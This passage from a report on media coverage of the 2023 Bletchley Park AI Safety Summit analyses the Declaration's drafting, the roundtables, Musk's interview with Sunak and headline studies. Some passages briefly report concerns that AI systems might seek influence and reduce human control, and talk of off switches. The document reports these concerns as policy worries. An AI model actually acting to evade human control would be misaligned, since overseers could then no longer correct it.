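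The evidence for upstaging also supports Martin's view. If Harris pressed her colleagues to finish the order because she didn't want to arrive in London without it, Sunak's summit had given the White House a deadline.

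## The Bletchley Declaration and the word "catastrophic"

British officials released the summit's main document, the Bletchley Declaration, on the morning of 1 November, before Harris spoke. It was about a thousand words long. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had agreed to it, including China, the United States, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

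Governments usually publish a joint statement at the end of a summit, but the Bletchley Declaration came out early. According to The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023), the timing suggested that leaders had already agreed on all they could and that the meetings were unlikely to add much. The early release also gave reporters something to quote on a day when most of the talks were private.

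### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The full text, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has ten paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Subject | Risks it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The benefits of AI, and the aim of making it safe and "human-centric" | None in particular |
| 2 | AI already in use in housing, employment, health, education and justice | Present uses, but no harms named |
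| 3 | Human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content | Present harms |
| 4 | Misuse of the most capable models, and problems in controlling them | Frontier risks |
| 5 | International cooperation, and national rules that leave room for innovation | Both, with a stronger promise on frontier risks |
| 6 | The roles of companies, civil society and academics, and help for developing countries | Global inequality |
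| 7 | The responsibilities of companies that build frontier models | Frontier risks |
| 8 | A joint agenda of shared evidence and national policies | Frontier risks |
| 9 | A network for scientific research on frontier AI safety | Frontier risks |
| 10 | Further dialogue, and another meeting in 2024 | AI in general, and frontier research |

In the third paragraph the governments recognised "significant risks" in daily life and listed about a dozen concerns, from human rights to data protection. They called all of these "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". But they offered little beyond welcoming work going on elsewhere and, two paragraphs later, resolving to cooperate on a "broad range of risks" through existing forums. The drafting was also careless, since the governments literally agreed that "bias mitigation" needs to be addressed, when they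 presumably meant bias.

The fourth paragraph is longer and more specific. The governments expected frontier AI to pose "particular safety risks", through either deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that make disinformation worse. In a phrase that many reporters quoted, they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the models' "most significant capabilities". They called it "especially urgent" to understand these risks better, which is a little stronger than the "urgency" of the previous paragraph.

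The Declaration uses the word "catastrophic" once and never uses "extinction" or "existential", although Sunak had quoted the May statement on extinction six days earlier. The governments did not say how large a catastrophic harm would be or who would suffer it. An engineered pandemic would qualify, and so might a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals.

The declaration's joint agenda shows the governments' priorities better than its adjectives do. The governments promised to build shared evidence about frontier risks, develop policies to deal with those risks and support a research network on frontier safety, but they planned nothing comparable for biased hiring software or wrongful arrests.

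### What the negotiators changed

An earlier draft, dated 16 October and quoted by Milligan and Deutsch, was more alarming. Officials hoped to settle the text by 25 October. The draft described misuse and control as the most significant frontier risks and warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", which was close to one of the scenarios in the British discussion paper. The final text referred instead to "unintended issues of control", a much vaguer phrase that could cover anything from a machine pursuing power to an inconvenient software fault.

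Negotiators also removed the word "dangerous", which appeared in four of the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted. "Potentially dangerous" capabilities became "potentially harmful" ones, and the "most dangerous capabilities" became the "most significant". The negotiators toned down much of the language around "catastrophic" but kept the word itself when they changed "significant, even catastrophic, harm" to "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

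Keeping the word "catastrophic" in the final declaration was a success for Sunak, who had wanted other governments to accept it. It also made the headlines fairly predictable, since Bloomberg had used "catastrophic harm" in the headline of its report on the draft two weeks before the summit.

### Catastrophe, diplomacy and missing rules

Reporters could get three stories out of the Declaration: governments had warned of a catastrophe, China and the United States had agreed to the same text, and nobody had accepted binding rules. Many articles included all three, but a headline usually had room for only one or two.

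In the Guardian's print edition, Stacey and Milmo's *World powers sign joint declaration warning AI poses 'catastrophic' risk* (2023) opened by reporting that Britain, the United States, the EU and China had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The Associated Press' *Countries at a UK summit pledge to tackle AI's potentially 'catastrophic' risks* (2023), which Quartz carried, also led with the danger. PBS ran the agency's story under a headline that omitted "potentially".

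Other coverage emphasized diplomacy. The Washington Post's story appeared on the trade site Data Center Knowledge with "adversaries and allies" in the headline and no mention of catastrophe. Reuters' *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety* (James and Suleiman, 2023) opened by describing an effort to boost global cooperation. The South China Morning Post in Hong Kong published another Reuters story, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), with China first in the headline.

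Reporters had plenty of material for a story about China and America agreeing. Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared the stage with Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister, and both gave speeches. Michael Kratsios, US chief technology officer under Donald Trump, told the Washington Post that he was "extremely disappointed" to see the Chinese government there. But readers could learn from a "China and America agree" headline only who had taken part, and not whether the two countries had agreed about killer viruses or unfair loans.

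The UK government (2023) also opened its press release with diplomacy, announcing a "world-first agreement" on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Officials probably also supplied the catastrophe story. *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, from ADS, the trade body for British aerospace and defence companies, follows the press release closely and includes the phrase on catastrophic harm.

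Many articles mentioned the lack of binding rules, but fewer headlines did. Associated Press reporters called the agreement "light on details" and noted that it did not propose a way to regulate AI. The trade magazine ITPro gave the subject more prominence. It first reported that some people wanted more specific commitments, in *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, and later ran a harsher article, *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Meyer (2023) was kinder in Fortune's *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, and thought it natural that a first agreement between "frenemies and outright rivals" would contain few firm commitments.

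Meyer's explanation connects two of the stories, because a text that both Washington and Beijing could accept was unlikely to impose much on either. The word "appropriate" appears nine times in the Declaration, often to let each government decide what to do.

Some coverage led with none of the three. The headline of the BBC's story on the opening day was about Elon Musk and world leaders coming to Bletchley Park.

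### How one word set the frame

The best evidence of how "catastrophic" affected the coverage is an article whose headline changed during the day. The headline on an early version of The New York Times' *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause ‘Catastrophic’ Harm* (2023) raised the question of whether global leaders could "get a handle on A.I." and described the summit as a start. The reporters first mentioned the Declaration in the sixth paragraph, describing it as a pledge of international cooperation and continued dialogue. The lines they quoted from it were about working together.

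About two hours later, the Declaration was in the article's fourth paragraph, and the reporters now described it as a warning about the dangers of frontier AI. They had added the sentence on "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and editors had taken the new headline from it. The Declaration itself had not changed. Puerto Rico's San Juan Daily Star reprinted Satariano and Specia's article under the new headline, *Global leaders warn AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ harm*.

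"Catastrophic" is an understandable choice for an editor because it is vivid, while much of the Declaration is abstract diplomatic prose, and few readers would stop for "human-centric" or "plurilateral". Quotation marks make it clear that the governments chose the word. It was also more surprising from 28 governments than it would have been from a campaigner.

In Robert Entman's terms, editors who quote the word also select a problem and a remedy. The problem is very large harm from very capable models, and the remedy is the governments' answer, research and testing. If editors had quoted "bias" from the third paragraph instead, readers might have thought of discrimination law and asked why the governments had promised nothing on it.

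News coverage tended to drop the qualifications around the word. The governments had written of "potential" harm, and only from the most significant capabilities of certain models. PBS's headline left out this qualifier. The Washington Post's quotation began at "catastrophic harm", without the preceding "serious, even", so it gave only the most severe harm in the Declaration's range. Stacey and Milmo kept "potentially" in their first sentence but added "to humanity", which isn't in the Declaration and moves the meaning towards extinction. RBC-Ukraine's *'Catastrophic danger'* (2023), a retelling of the Guardian's story, went further. Its headline had "catastrophic danger" in quotation marks, and its photograph was captioned "A bunch of countries opposed to AI", although the Declaration's first sentence is about AI's "enormous global opportunities".

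Even so, the "catastrophic" headlines were a reasonable guide to what the governments had agreed to work on. A headline about bias would have matched one paragraph of the declaration but misrepresented the agenda. The focus on catastrophe did hide the governments' admission that present harms were urgent too, which campaigners could have used to ask what the governments planned to do about those harms.

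Two commentators also chose different passages of the Declaration, each finding support for his own priorities. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, the British professional body for computing, welcomed the attention to "AI issues that are a problem today". He singled out disinformation, which he thought more pressing than speculation about existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, published by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed an international consensus that future systems could cause catastrophic harms.

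### Complaints from both sides

People worried about extinction were pleased with the list of countries but less pleased with the wording. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor graded the wording "maybe B+", which was slightly better than they had expected. But it did not mention an AI takeover or the death of every human. The contributor hoped for stronger agreements "with teeth".

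An Australian in the same discussion explained that even "catastrophic" seemed like progress because Ed Husic, the minister who represented Australia, had dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article that June. In August a senior adviser to his department had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers drawing up rules for a colony on Mars. Three months later Australia agreed to a text that treated such risks as urgent.

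Scientists had asked for much more. Meyer, citing the Financial Times, wrote that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement demanding stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity". The scientists who met at Ditchley Park had wanted compulsory registration of powerful models, but the governments only "encourage" companies to be open about their plans.

Critics concerned with present harms had nearly the opposite complaint. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) quotes several of them. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the summit's focus on frontier AI, long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism meant ignoring a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. He argued that this research had already produced technical and legal solutions, so a call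 for more research was "a step in the wrong direction". Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education, called the emphasis on extinction dangerous because it drew attention away from harms such as surveillance of marginalised groups.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz said that "agreeing that AI is risky is no progress" because everybody already knew that. She thought Biden's executive order was much more successful, and that the summit would have failed if it left behind only nice photographs and a "toothless and vague declaration".

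John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected that the governments had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN's development goals. He hoped this was a quiet admission that the focus on existential risk had been too narrow, but he also wondered whether the governments wanted a politically neutral word "under which different factions could gather".

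Tasioulas found the meaning of safety too broad, while Mittelstadt found it too narrow. Their judgements fit different parts of the document, since the opening paragraphs cover nearly everything people want from AI and the agenda covers mainly frontier models. That contrast is the best evidence for the suspicion that present harms were included only as a formality. The existential-risk camp has a weaker case that the governments neglected its concerns. The governments avoided its vocabulary, but they included misuse and loss of control in both the text and the programme of work.

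### What the closed sessions covered

The official summaries of the roundtables, which no government had to sign, are less cautious than the Declaration about both kinds of risk. British officials published them after discussing the main points with each roundtable's chair, so the summaries show what participants raised but not how many agreed.

The most striking of the UK government's summaries of the first day covers the roundtable on loss of control. Participants declined to rule out an existential threat from future models and discussed "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in" some frontier development. The Declaration contains nothing similar. Participants in the scientists' roundtable wanted research on "non-removable off switches".

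Participants in the roundtable on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, were just as direct about present harms. They wanted governments to make better use of their existing powers and clarify how current rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI. They wanted tests that measured a model's effects on society in real use. They also asked for a wide range of citizens, including young people, to have a say, much as the organisers of the open letter to Sunak had done.

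Participants also went further than Sunak on regulation. A session chaired by Michelle Donelan, his own technology secretary, concluded that companies' safety policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Another roundtable argued that regulation can drive innovation. Ana Valdivia, also of the Oxford Internet Institute, cited that session as a reason for Britain to start regulating.

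Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Washington Post that government officials on one of her panels had focused on current harms, including those from automated systems in criminal justice. She thought ministers accepted that frontier risks were important but believed they "must also tackle" problems affecting people now.

On the second day, present harms came up in discussion of elections. According to the UK government's summary, participants said that frontier AI made disinformation easier to produce and more realistic. They described these risks as "already materialising", with many countries due to vote the following year. Much of the rest of the day's published discussion was about benefits, such as better public services and earlier diagnosis of disease.

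The roundtable chairs reported back in a livestream at the end of the first day, and Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* covered what they said. But reporters had been able to quote the Declaration since the morning. A chair's account of a long private discussion was also harder to turn into a headline than a sentence that 28 governments had approved.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) has a separate section on current risks. Officials recorded calls to tackle these risks with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". They also promised that Britain's new institute would study social harms such as bias as well as loss of control.

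Schaake's roundtable had described an "existential threat" to democracy, but officials changed one word in the Chair's Summary, the summit's final account, and called it an "urgent threat." Harris had tried on Wednesday to claim the word "existential" for present harms.

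## Elon Musk's interview with Sunak and the reporting on jobs

After the summit closed on Thursday 2 November, Sunak returned to London to interview Elon Musk on stage at Lancaster House. Musk had warned for nearly a decade that AI could threaten human survival, and he had signed the March letter asking laboratories to pause. In July he had launched his own AI company. A few hours before the interview, he posted a cartoon on X in which Britain, the United States, Europe and China all warned of the risks of AI while secretly wanting to develop it first.

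### Who could ask questions

Priya Lakhani, the founder of an educational AI company, introduced Musk and Sunak, according to City A.M.'s *X owner Elon Musk tells PM Rishi Sunak AI will eventually mean*. More than 300 business leaders attended, Villegas (2023) reported in *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach a point* for the Scottish political magazine Holyrood. Reporters put the length of the conversation at between 40 minutes and an hour.

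Sunak interviewed Musk. Guests from the technology industry could also ask questions but journalists could not, according to the BBC's *There will come a point when no job is needed*. Downing Street kept television cameras out and released its own footage. Nobody broadcast the event live, and the full recording was due to appear at nine that evening on X, which Musk owned.

A New Statesman (2023) reporter, sitting in the back rows where officials had put the press, called the event a "fawning, softball interview" held entirely on Musk's terms. Stacey's (2023) Guardian article, *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host*, focused on the prime minister's performance. Stacey also noted that reporters had questioned Musk outside the summit on Wednesday. On Thursday, however, none of them could ask him to explain the most newsworthy thing he said.

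### Danger and the end of work

The American magazine Skeptic published a long transcript of the interview in June 2024. Musk talked about danger first. He had watched OpenAI's models improve from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and he thought that if this progress continued, it would lead to a machine far more intelligent than people. He compared it to a genie who grants every wish, and said that "usually those stories don't end well". He expected AI to do more good than harm, but said that the probability of it going bad was "not zero percent".

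Musk proposed a government "referee" for AI. He said most software does not need one because an app that crashes is not a catastrophe, but a digital superintelligence might endanger the public. In his view, officials who could see what companies were doing and tell the public would have a lot of influence, even without firm rules or powers of enforcement. Sunak answered that he hoped to do better than that, though he had just told reporters at the summit that it was too early to legislate.

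Musk was less sure about open-source models. He estimated they were six to 12 months behind closed ones. If AI improves fivefold in a year, a model a year behind is five times worse, a gap he thought might be acceptable. But he said open models would eventually reach human level, and admitted, "I don't quite know what to do about it."

Skeptic's text of the interview leaves out several passages, and neither man uses the words "extinction" or "existential" in what remains. One omitted passage contains Musk's most vivid warning, that a humanoid robot could chase a person anywhere and might turn unfriendly after a software update. He wanted such robots to have an off switch. Sunak replied that everyone had seen the films, and that off switches had come up at Bletchley Park.

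Musk mentioned one technology that was already hurting people, deepfake videos. He said they were now sometimes more convincing than real ones, but he meant this as evidence of how quickly AI was improving. A day earlier, Harris had talked about how an abusive man could use deepfakes against his partner.

Later in the interview, Sunak asked about jobs. Musk called AI "the most disruptive force in history" and said that "there will come a point where no job is needed", though people could still work for personal satisfaction. He predicted that everyone would have a "universal high income", with no shortage of goods or services, and that the difficulty would be finding meaning in life. He cited the Olympics as a reason for hope, since people still race each other even though machines are faster.

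In both his warning and his forecast about work, Musk assumed that engineers will build something smarter than the smartest human. He warned that people would need an off switch in case it went badly, and forecast that they would not need jobs if it went well. He used the image of a genie for both outcomes. He gave no date for the end of work and did not explain how people who no longer earned wages would receive an income. If a few companies owned the machines that did all the work, abundance alone would not give everyone else money to live on.

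### Sunak's answers on employment

Sunak, the summit's host, introduced the subject of jobs by saying that people asked him about it more than about the risks he and Musk had been discussing. He came close to agreeing with Gina Neff, who had complained to the BBC a week earlier that the concerns most people cared about were not on the summit's agenda.

He then made his usual case for optimism, saying that AI was already creating jobs and that people should think of it as a "co-pilot" that helps them work better. He cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that, as he remembered it, found that about 60% of jobs had not existed 40 years earlier. He said his own task was to provide good schools and retraining. Villegas also quoted him as saying that more productive technology makes things cheaper and benefits the economy.

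This is a reasonable reply to someone who fears a wave of automation like the earlier ones, but it doesn't answer Musk. In the past, people who lost their work to machines could move to jobs that machines could not do. An AI that can do everything could do the new jobs too. The statistic also doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

Reporters disagreed about how far Sunak had challenged Musk. The Independent's *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk* reported that the two men had "clashed" (Forrest, 2023). Time's *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* described Sunak's discomfort (Henshall, 2023). The New Statesman complained that when Musk promised an age of abundance, Sunak laughed "obligingly" and did not ask where the energy or materials would come from.

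A clip on Dailymotion includes the reply that Skeptic left out. "I'm somebody who believes work gives you meaning," Sunak said, and he asked where people would find drive and purpose if much of their work disappeared. Elsewhere in the interview, he called universal high income "a nice phrase" and said that his job was to help people reach the "largely positive place" Musk had described. Sunak worried about life without work but did not dispute Musk's prediction, so "clashed" is too strong.

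### What the headlines carried

Most editors chose the end of work. Of 20 articles about the interview from British, Irish and American outlets, 11 had it in the headline. Besides the BBC, City A.M., Villegas, Forrest and Henshall, they were:

- ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time* (2023)
- The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), which was a Financial Times story
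- a story in The Irish News (2023)
- *ANY IDEAS?* by Glaze and Huskisson (2023), in the Daily Mirror, with a line above the story about robots doing "all our jobs"
- *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* by Taylor (2023), in Fortune
- *Elon Musk sees an AI future where ‘no job is needed’* by Korn, for CNN

Only three headlines were mainly about danger. Those from BreakingNews.ie (2023) and Mediaite, *Elon Musk And Rishi Sunak Talk Robot Kill-Switches At AI Safety Summit*, were about robots that can chase you. The headline on Seal's (2023) Bloomberg story was about regulation and the threat to mankind. Smout's (2023) Reuters headline, *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak chat China, killer robots and the meaning of life*, combined danger with other topics, but the story opened with Musk's support for inviting China.

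The other five headlines had different subjects. Those in the Guardian and the New Statesman were about Sunak's behaviour, while the trade site IoT World Today ran a positive headline, *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit*. LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (2023) was about a row between the parties, and GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) was about Musk's reputation. The twenty articles are not a systematic sample, and some shared agency copy, but the headlines clearly favoured jobs.

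Editors could make the same prediction sound like a loss or a liberation. "Render all jobs obsolete" and "eliminate the need for jobs" are alarming, at least to people who depend on their wages, while Forrest's headline had Musk saying that "we won't need to work", which sounds appealing. Musk considered his forecast mostly good news, but Personnel Today, a magazine for human-resources staff, turned it into a warning by mistakenly quoting him as calling AI the most "destructive" force in history instead of the most "disruptive".

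Several outlets also reported Musk's prediction about jobs as part of the summit. The Irish Times wrote in its headline that he had told the "AI safety summit" that jobs would become obsolete, and the Mirror wrote that he had told "PM's A.I summit". He made the prediction after the summit had ended, in a different building. Readers of this coverage could easily conclude that governments had met at Bletchley Park to discuss mass unemployment, a subject British officials had deliberately left to other forums.

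Michael Frank, the think-tank analyst who defended the summit's narrow scope, saw the interview as a fitting end to it. He wrote for CSIS that both events had "elevated long-term artificial intelligence (AI) risks to the forefront" of the discussion on safety. This is a fair description of the interview, much of which was about superintelligence, off switches and the need for a referee. But it describes the headlines about jobs poorly if "long-term risk" means a danger to humanity. Frank put the displacement of workers in another category, with bias and inequality, among the effects of AI spreading through society.

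His view is more defensible if "long-term" refers only to time. For readers in 2023, a world in which nobody needs a job was as distant as a rogue superintelligence, and it depended on the same technology. The interview did move attention towards the far future, but most headlines were about the end of work rather than human extinction.

Musk had drawn more attention to AI's dangers the day before. The Daily Mail's front page on Thursday morning, hours before the interview, was about his "chilling" warning on AI, according to a round-up in The Independent. By Friday the Mail was leading on a political memoir. Sunak's question about employment probably explains some of the change in coverage, because it gave Musk the chance to say something new when editors had already had a day to use his warnings.

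### Workers' complaints about AI

Unions also talked about jobs that week, but they focused on how AI was already affecting workers. Kate Bell of the TUC said AI was "already making life-changing decisions" about how people work and who gets hired or fired. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* quoted her alongside Lawrence Webb, the president of a professional body for workplace safety. Webb thought AI could make work safer, but warned in October that employers without the experience to use it properly might put their staff at risk.

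The practice Bell described is usually called algorithmic management. In a warehouse, for example, staff might carry scanners that time every task, while software compares each person with a target, warns those who fall behind, and recommends dismissing anyone who collects too many warnings. A worker slowed by a blocked aisle or a bad back may have nobody to explain this to. Because the job still exists, a forecast of how many jobs AI will destroy would not count this worker. Sunak's "co-pilot" answer also misses the problem, because the software here is closer to a supervisor than an assistant.

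Musk's story and the unions' story could both appear under a headline about AI and jobs, but in Robert Entman's terms they have different problems, causes and remedies. Musk sees the problem as a loss of purpose, caused by a machine more capable than people, and his remedy is a high income for all. In his account, no employer has done anything wrong. The unions object to unfair treatment, which they attribute to the way employers use software, and they want a say for workers and rules that managers must follow. Biden's order belonged to the unions' story, since it included an instruction to the Labor Department on the monitoring of staff.

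Some cases fall in between. That November, the Guardian reported anger at BT's technology chief, who had compared people losing their jobs to AI with horses replaced by the car. Like Musk, he was talking about replacement, but he worked for a company whose own staff might be replaced.

Henshall, Forrest, Villegas, The Irish Times and City A.M. reported Musk's prediction at length, but none quoted a union or a worker. The Irish Times and City A.M. relied mostly on Musk and Sunak, though City A.M. added comments on the summit from Michelle Donelan and Yoshua Bengio. Late-night deadlines may partly explain the choice of speakers, but Forrest's story, published before one in the morning, already included a response from the Labour Party.

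Sunak told Musk he wanted more Britons to give up "the security of a regular paycheck" and "be comfortable with failing", so that they would start companies. Jonathan Ashworth, a Labour frontbencher, called him out of touch for saying so during "the worst cost of living crisis in memory". LBC had made this the headline by Friday morning. The story was about present hardship, but nobody in it complained about AI.

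Some of the same newsrooms, including the Financial Times, had covered the open letter to Sunak earlier in the week. But the Financial Times story on the end of jobs, as The Irish Times printed it, included nothing from any of the letter's signatories. A union leader was an obvious person to call about the letter because journalists treated it as a story about who had been invited to Bletchley Park. They treated the interview as a story about the future of work, and apparently did not see union leaders as obvious sources for that.

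The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, had tried to connect the two subjects. It held an event called "Making the Future Work" on the summit's opening day, and the AI Fringe held more sessions on employment and skills on the day of the interview. Afterwards the institute published a response, "AI as Co-Pilot? Why work and workers deserve better", which addressed Sunak's favourite comparison of AI to a co-pilot.

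Connected by Data listed that response in its November newsletter and complained that the interview had overshadowed everything the summit achieved. The newsletter's "Non-summit AI" section linked to a Big Issue article on how algorithms and "oppressive digital tech" were "pushing workers to the brink".

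## Which risk led the headlines in Britain and the United States

Most headlines on Musk's interview left out his warnings in favour of his forecast about work. It is harder to say which danger led the news across the whole week, because nobody appears to have published a content analysis of the summit's coverage (a study that sorts a defined set of news texts into categories by stated rules and counts them). The existing studies of AI news cover months or years and are far larger than any quick count of one week's headlines, but the summit either makes up a tiny part of their material or falls outside it.

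### Twenty headlines from the week

A small sample of headlines from twelve general news outlets, six British and six American, gives a rough idea of the week's coverage. It includes at most one headline from each outlet on each of four events: Biden's order, the summit's opening day, Harris's speech and Musk's interview. It excludes opinion pieces and uses the later version where an outlet changed a headline during the day. Reuters is in neither group because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to a Canadian company.

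Each headline goes into one of five categories:

- **Extreme risk:** extinction, catastrophe or the loss of human control over AI.
- **Present harm:** damage that AI systems in use already do.
- **Both:** a clear reference to each of these.
- **Diplomacy and rivalry:** governments or leaders meeting, agreeing or competing, with no particular danger named.
- **Other:** everything else.

This report classifies a headline by the danger it names, even if the headline also mentions diplomacy. The Guardian's online headline on 1 November, "UK, US, EU and China sign declaration of AI's 'catastrophic' danger", therefore counts as extreme risk, although half of it is about who signed. The Associated Press headline on the story by Chan and Lawless (2023) also counts as extreme risk. Their story began with delegates agreeing "to work together to contain" potentially catastrophic risks. A coder who gave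 diplomacy precedence would classify both headlines as diplomacy.

| Outlet | Biden's order | Opening day | Harris's speech | Musk's interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | – | Extreme risk | – | Other |
| BBC | Diplomacy and rivalry | Diplomacy and rivalry | – | Other |
| The Times | – | Diplomacy and rivalry | – | – |
| The Independent | – | – | Both | Other |
| Daily Mirror | – | – | – | Other |
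| ITV News | – | – | – | Other |
| The New York Times | Other | Extreme risk | Present harm | – |
| The Washington Post | Other | Diplomacy and rivalry | – | – |
| Associated Press | Other | Extreme risk | – | – |
| ABC News | Other | – | – | – |
| CNN | – | – | – | Other |
| Time | – | – | – | Other |

One of the two difficult decisions was how to classify the New York Times' headline on Harris's speech, "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". It counts as a present harm because Harris says the harm is already here, and her examples were harms such as a lost health plan and a wrongful imprisonment. A coder who went by keywords would file it under extreme risk. "Both" would also be defensible, since the headline makes its point only if readers think of extinction first.

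Headlines about the end of work, such as the BBC's "Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will put an end to work", were also hard to classify. Campaigners that week often named lost jobs among the harms of AI, but Musk was talking about a distant future in which nobody needs a job, and he thought it mostly a good one. Such a future is not a catastrophe in the usual sense either, although someone who believes that people need work to have a purpose could call it a drastic loss of humanity's potential. These headlines therefore count as "other". This decision affects six of the twenty headlines, more than any other decision. If all six counted as present harm, that category would have seven headlines and extreme risk only three.

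| Subject of the headline | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | 1 | 2 |
| Present harm | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Diplomacy and rivalry | 3 | 1 |
| Other: the end of work | 4 | 2 |
| Other: new American rules | 0 | 4 |
| Other: Sunak as an interviewer | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Only five of the twenty headlines clearly refer to either kind of danger, more often to extreme risk. White House staff liked the only headline purely about present harm and circulated it, which made it easier to find than a headline they disliked would have been.

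On the summit's opening day, three of the six outlets used "catastrophic" in their headlines and the other three wrote about diplomacy. None led on bias, surveillance or disinformation. Extreme risk was therefore more prominent than present harms in news about the summit itself, but no more prominent than cooperation between governments.

That account was the UK government's own. Its press release on the Bletchley Declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, called the Declaration "landmark" in its headline. The Times ran the headline "Nations must work together to harness AI, King tells landmark summit". The American trade site TechRepublic called the pledge "landmark" in its headline, and TechRadar's *28 countries agree to develop AI safely and responsibly at Bletchley Park* was even closer to the official wording.

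The headlines in the two countries differed mostly because different events happened in each. Four American headlines were about new rules because Biden's order was domestic news. Musk spoke in London, and five of the ten British headlines were about his interview. The counts of headlines on extreme risk differed by only one, two against one, which is no evidence that American editors were more frightened.

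The sample is so small that recoding one headline changes a country's share by ten percentage points. A dash in the table means that no suitable headline turned up, not that the outlet ignored the event. The headlines for The Washington Post and the Associated Press come from sites that reprinted their stories and may have changed the headlines. The sample excludes Fox News and the Daily Mail, which had Musk's "chilling" warning on its front page. It also excludes the Post's preview, which had "Doom Is on the Agenda" in its headline, because it appeared the day before the summit opened. Nobody has checked the coding, and the categories do not show how many people saw each headline.

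### Sixteen thousand articles on AI's harms

The larger studies give a very different impression of how often extinction comes up in the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched a database of online news from around the world for 41 terms, from "artificial intelligence" to "predictive policing", and found about 1.2 million links. They kept only links to national news outlets with a political bias rating, which left 163,314, and managed to download the text of 42,853 articles.

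GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and wrote a one-sentence summary of each negative effect, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. It then assigned each summary to one type of risk, and the researchers combined the types into broader categories. An article with several summaries could appear in more than one category.

Existential risks, which the researchers defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, appeared in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles. Societal risks appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Within those categories, economic risks appeared in about 25% of articles, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, and discrimination in 13%, nearly twice the share for existential risks.

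The 7.2% is a share of only those articles that reported something bad about AI. As a share of all the articles the researchers downloaded, the figure is just under 3%.

It also leaves out much of what worried the organisers of the Bletchley Park summit. The researchers put help with chemical or biological weapons under content safety, with hate speech and sexual images. They put cyberattacks under legal and rights-related risks, with privacy and discrimination. A story about Sunak's fear that terrorists might use AI to build a weapon would therefore not count as existential unless it also mentioned the end of humanity.

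The societal category includes predictions that AI will replace workers, that election misinformation might appear, and that financial systems might become too complicated for anyone to understand, so it does not measure present harm alone. Allaham and colleagues concluded that the news media seemed more concerned with tangible present risks than with the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasise. Their figures show that extinction was clearly a minority subject, but give weaker support for the claim that coverage favoured present risks, because the researchers did not count how many of the other risks had already happened.

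### Missing articles and machine errors

Allaham and colleagues could download only 26% of the articles they wanted. Most of the rest were behind paywalls or registration pages, or had disappeared. This could skew the results, because newspapers that charge for access have different readers and often different specialists, and nobody knows whether they write more or less about extinction.

To test GPT-4o's accuracy, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and labelled 38 as existential. GPT-4o found 36 of these (95% recall), but only 75% of the summaries it labelled existential belonged in that category (75% precision). It must therefore have applied the label about 48 times, which was too often. If it made the same errors throughout, the true share of articles would be nearer 6% than 7%. An estimate from 38 examples is rough, but there is no sign that the model missed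 a large amount of writing about extinction.

GPT-4o was less reliable elsewhere. Its average score across all the categories was 0.60 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore reported results for only the six of their twelve broad categories in which it had found at least 70% of the right summaries.

The instructions to GPT-4o printed in the paper mistakenly define "existential threats" using the definition for unequal access to AI, although a list of definitions elsewhere in the paper has the correct text. If GPT-4o received the wrong definition, it seems to have relied on the category's name, since it still found nearly all the summaries about existential threats in the test.

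### British headlines before the summit

A study of British headlines from earlier in 2023 seems to show the opposite. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) read 671 British newspaper headlines about AI, published between 1 January and 30 May, and sorted them into themes. The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37%. Another 26% explained what AI is or announced a product.

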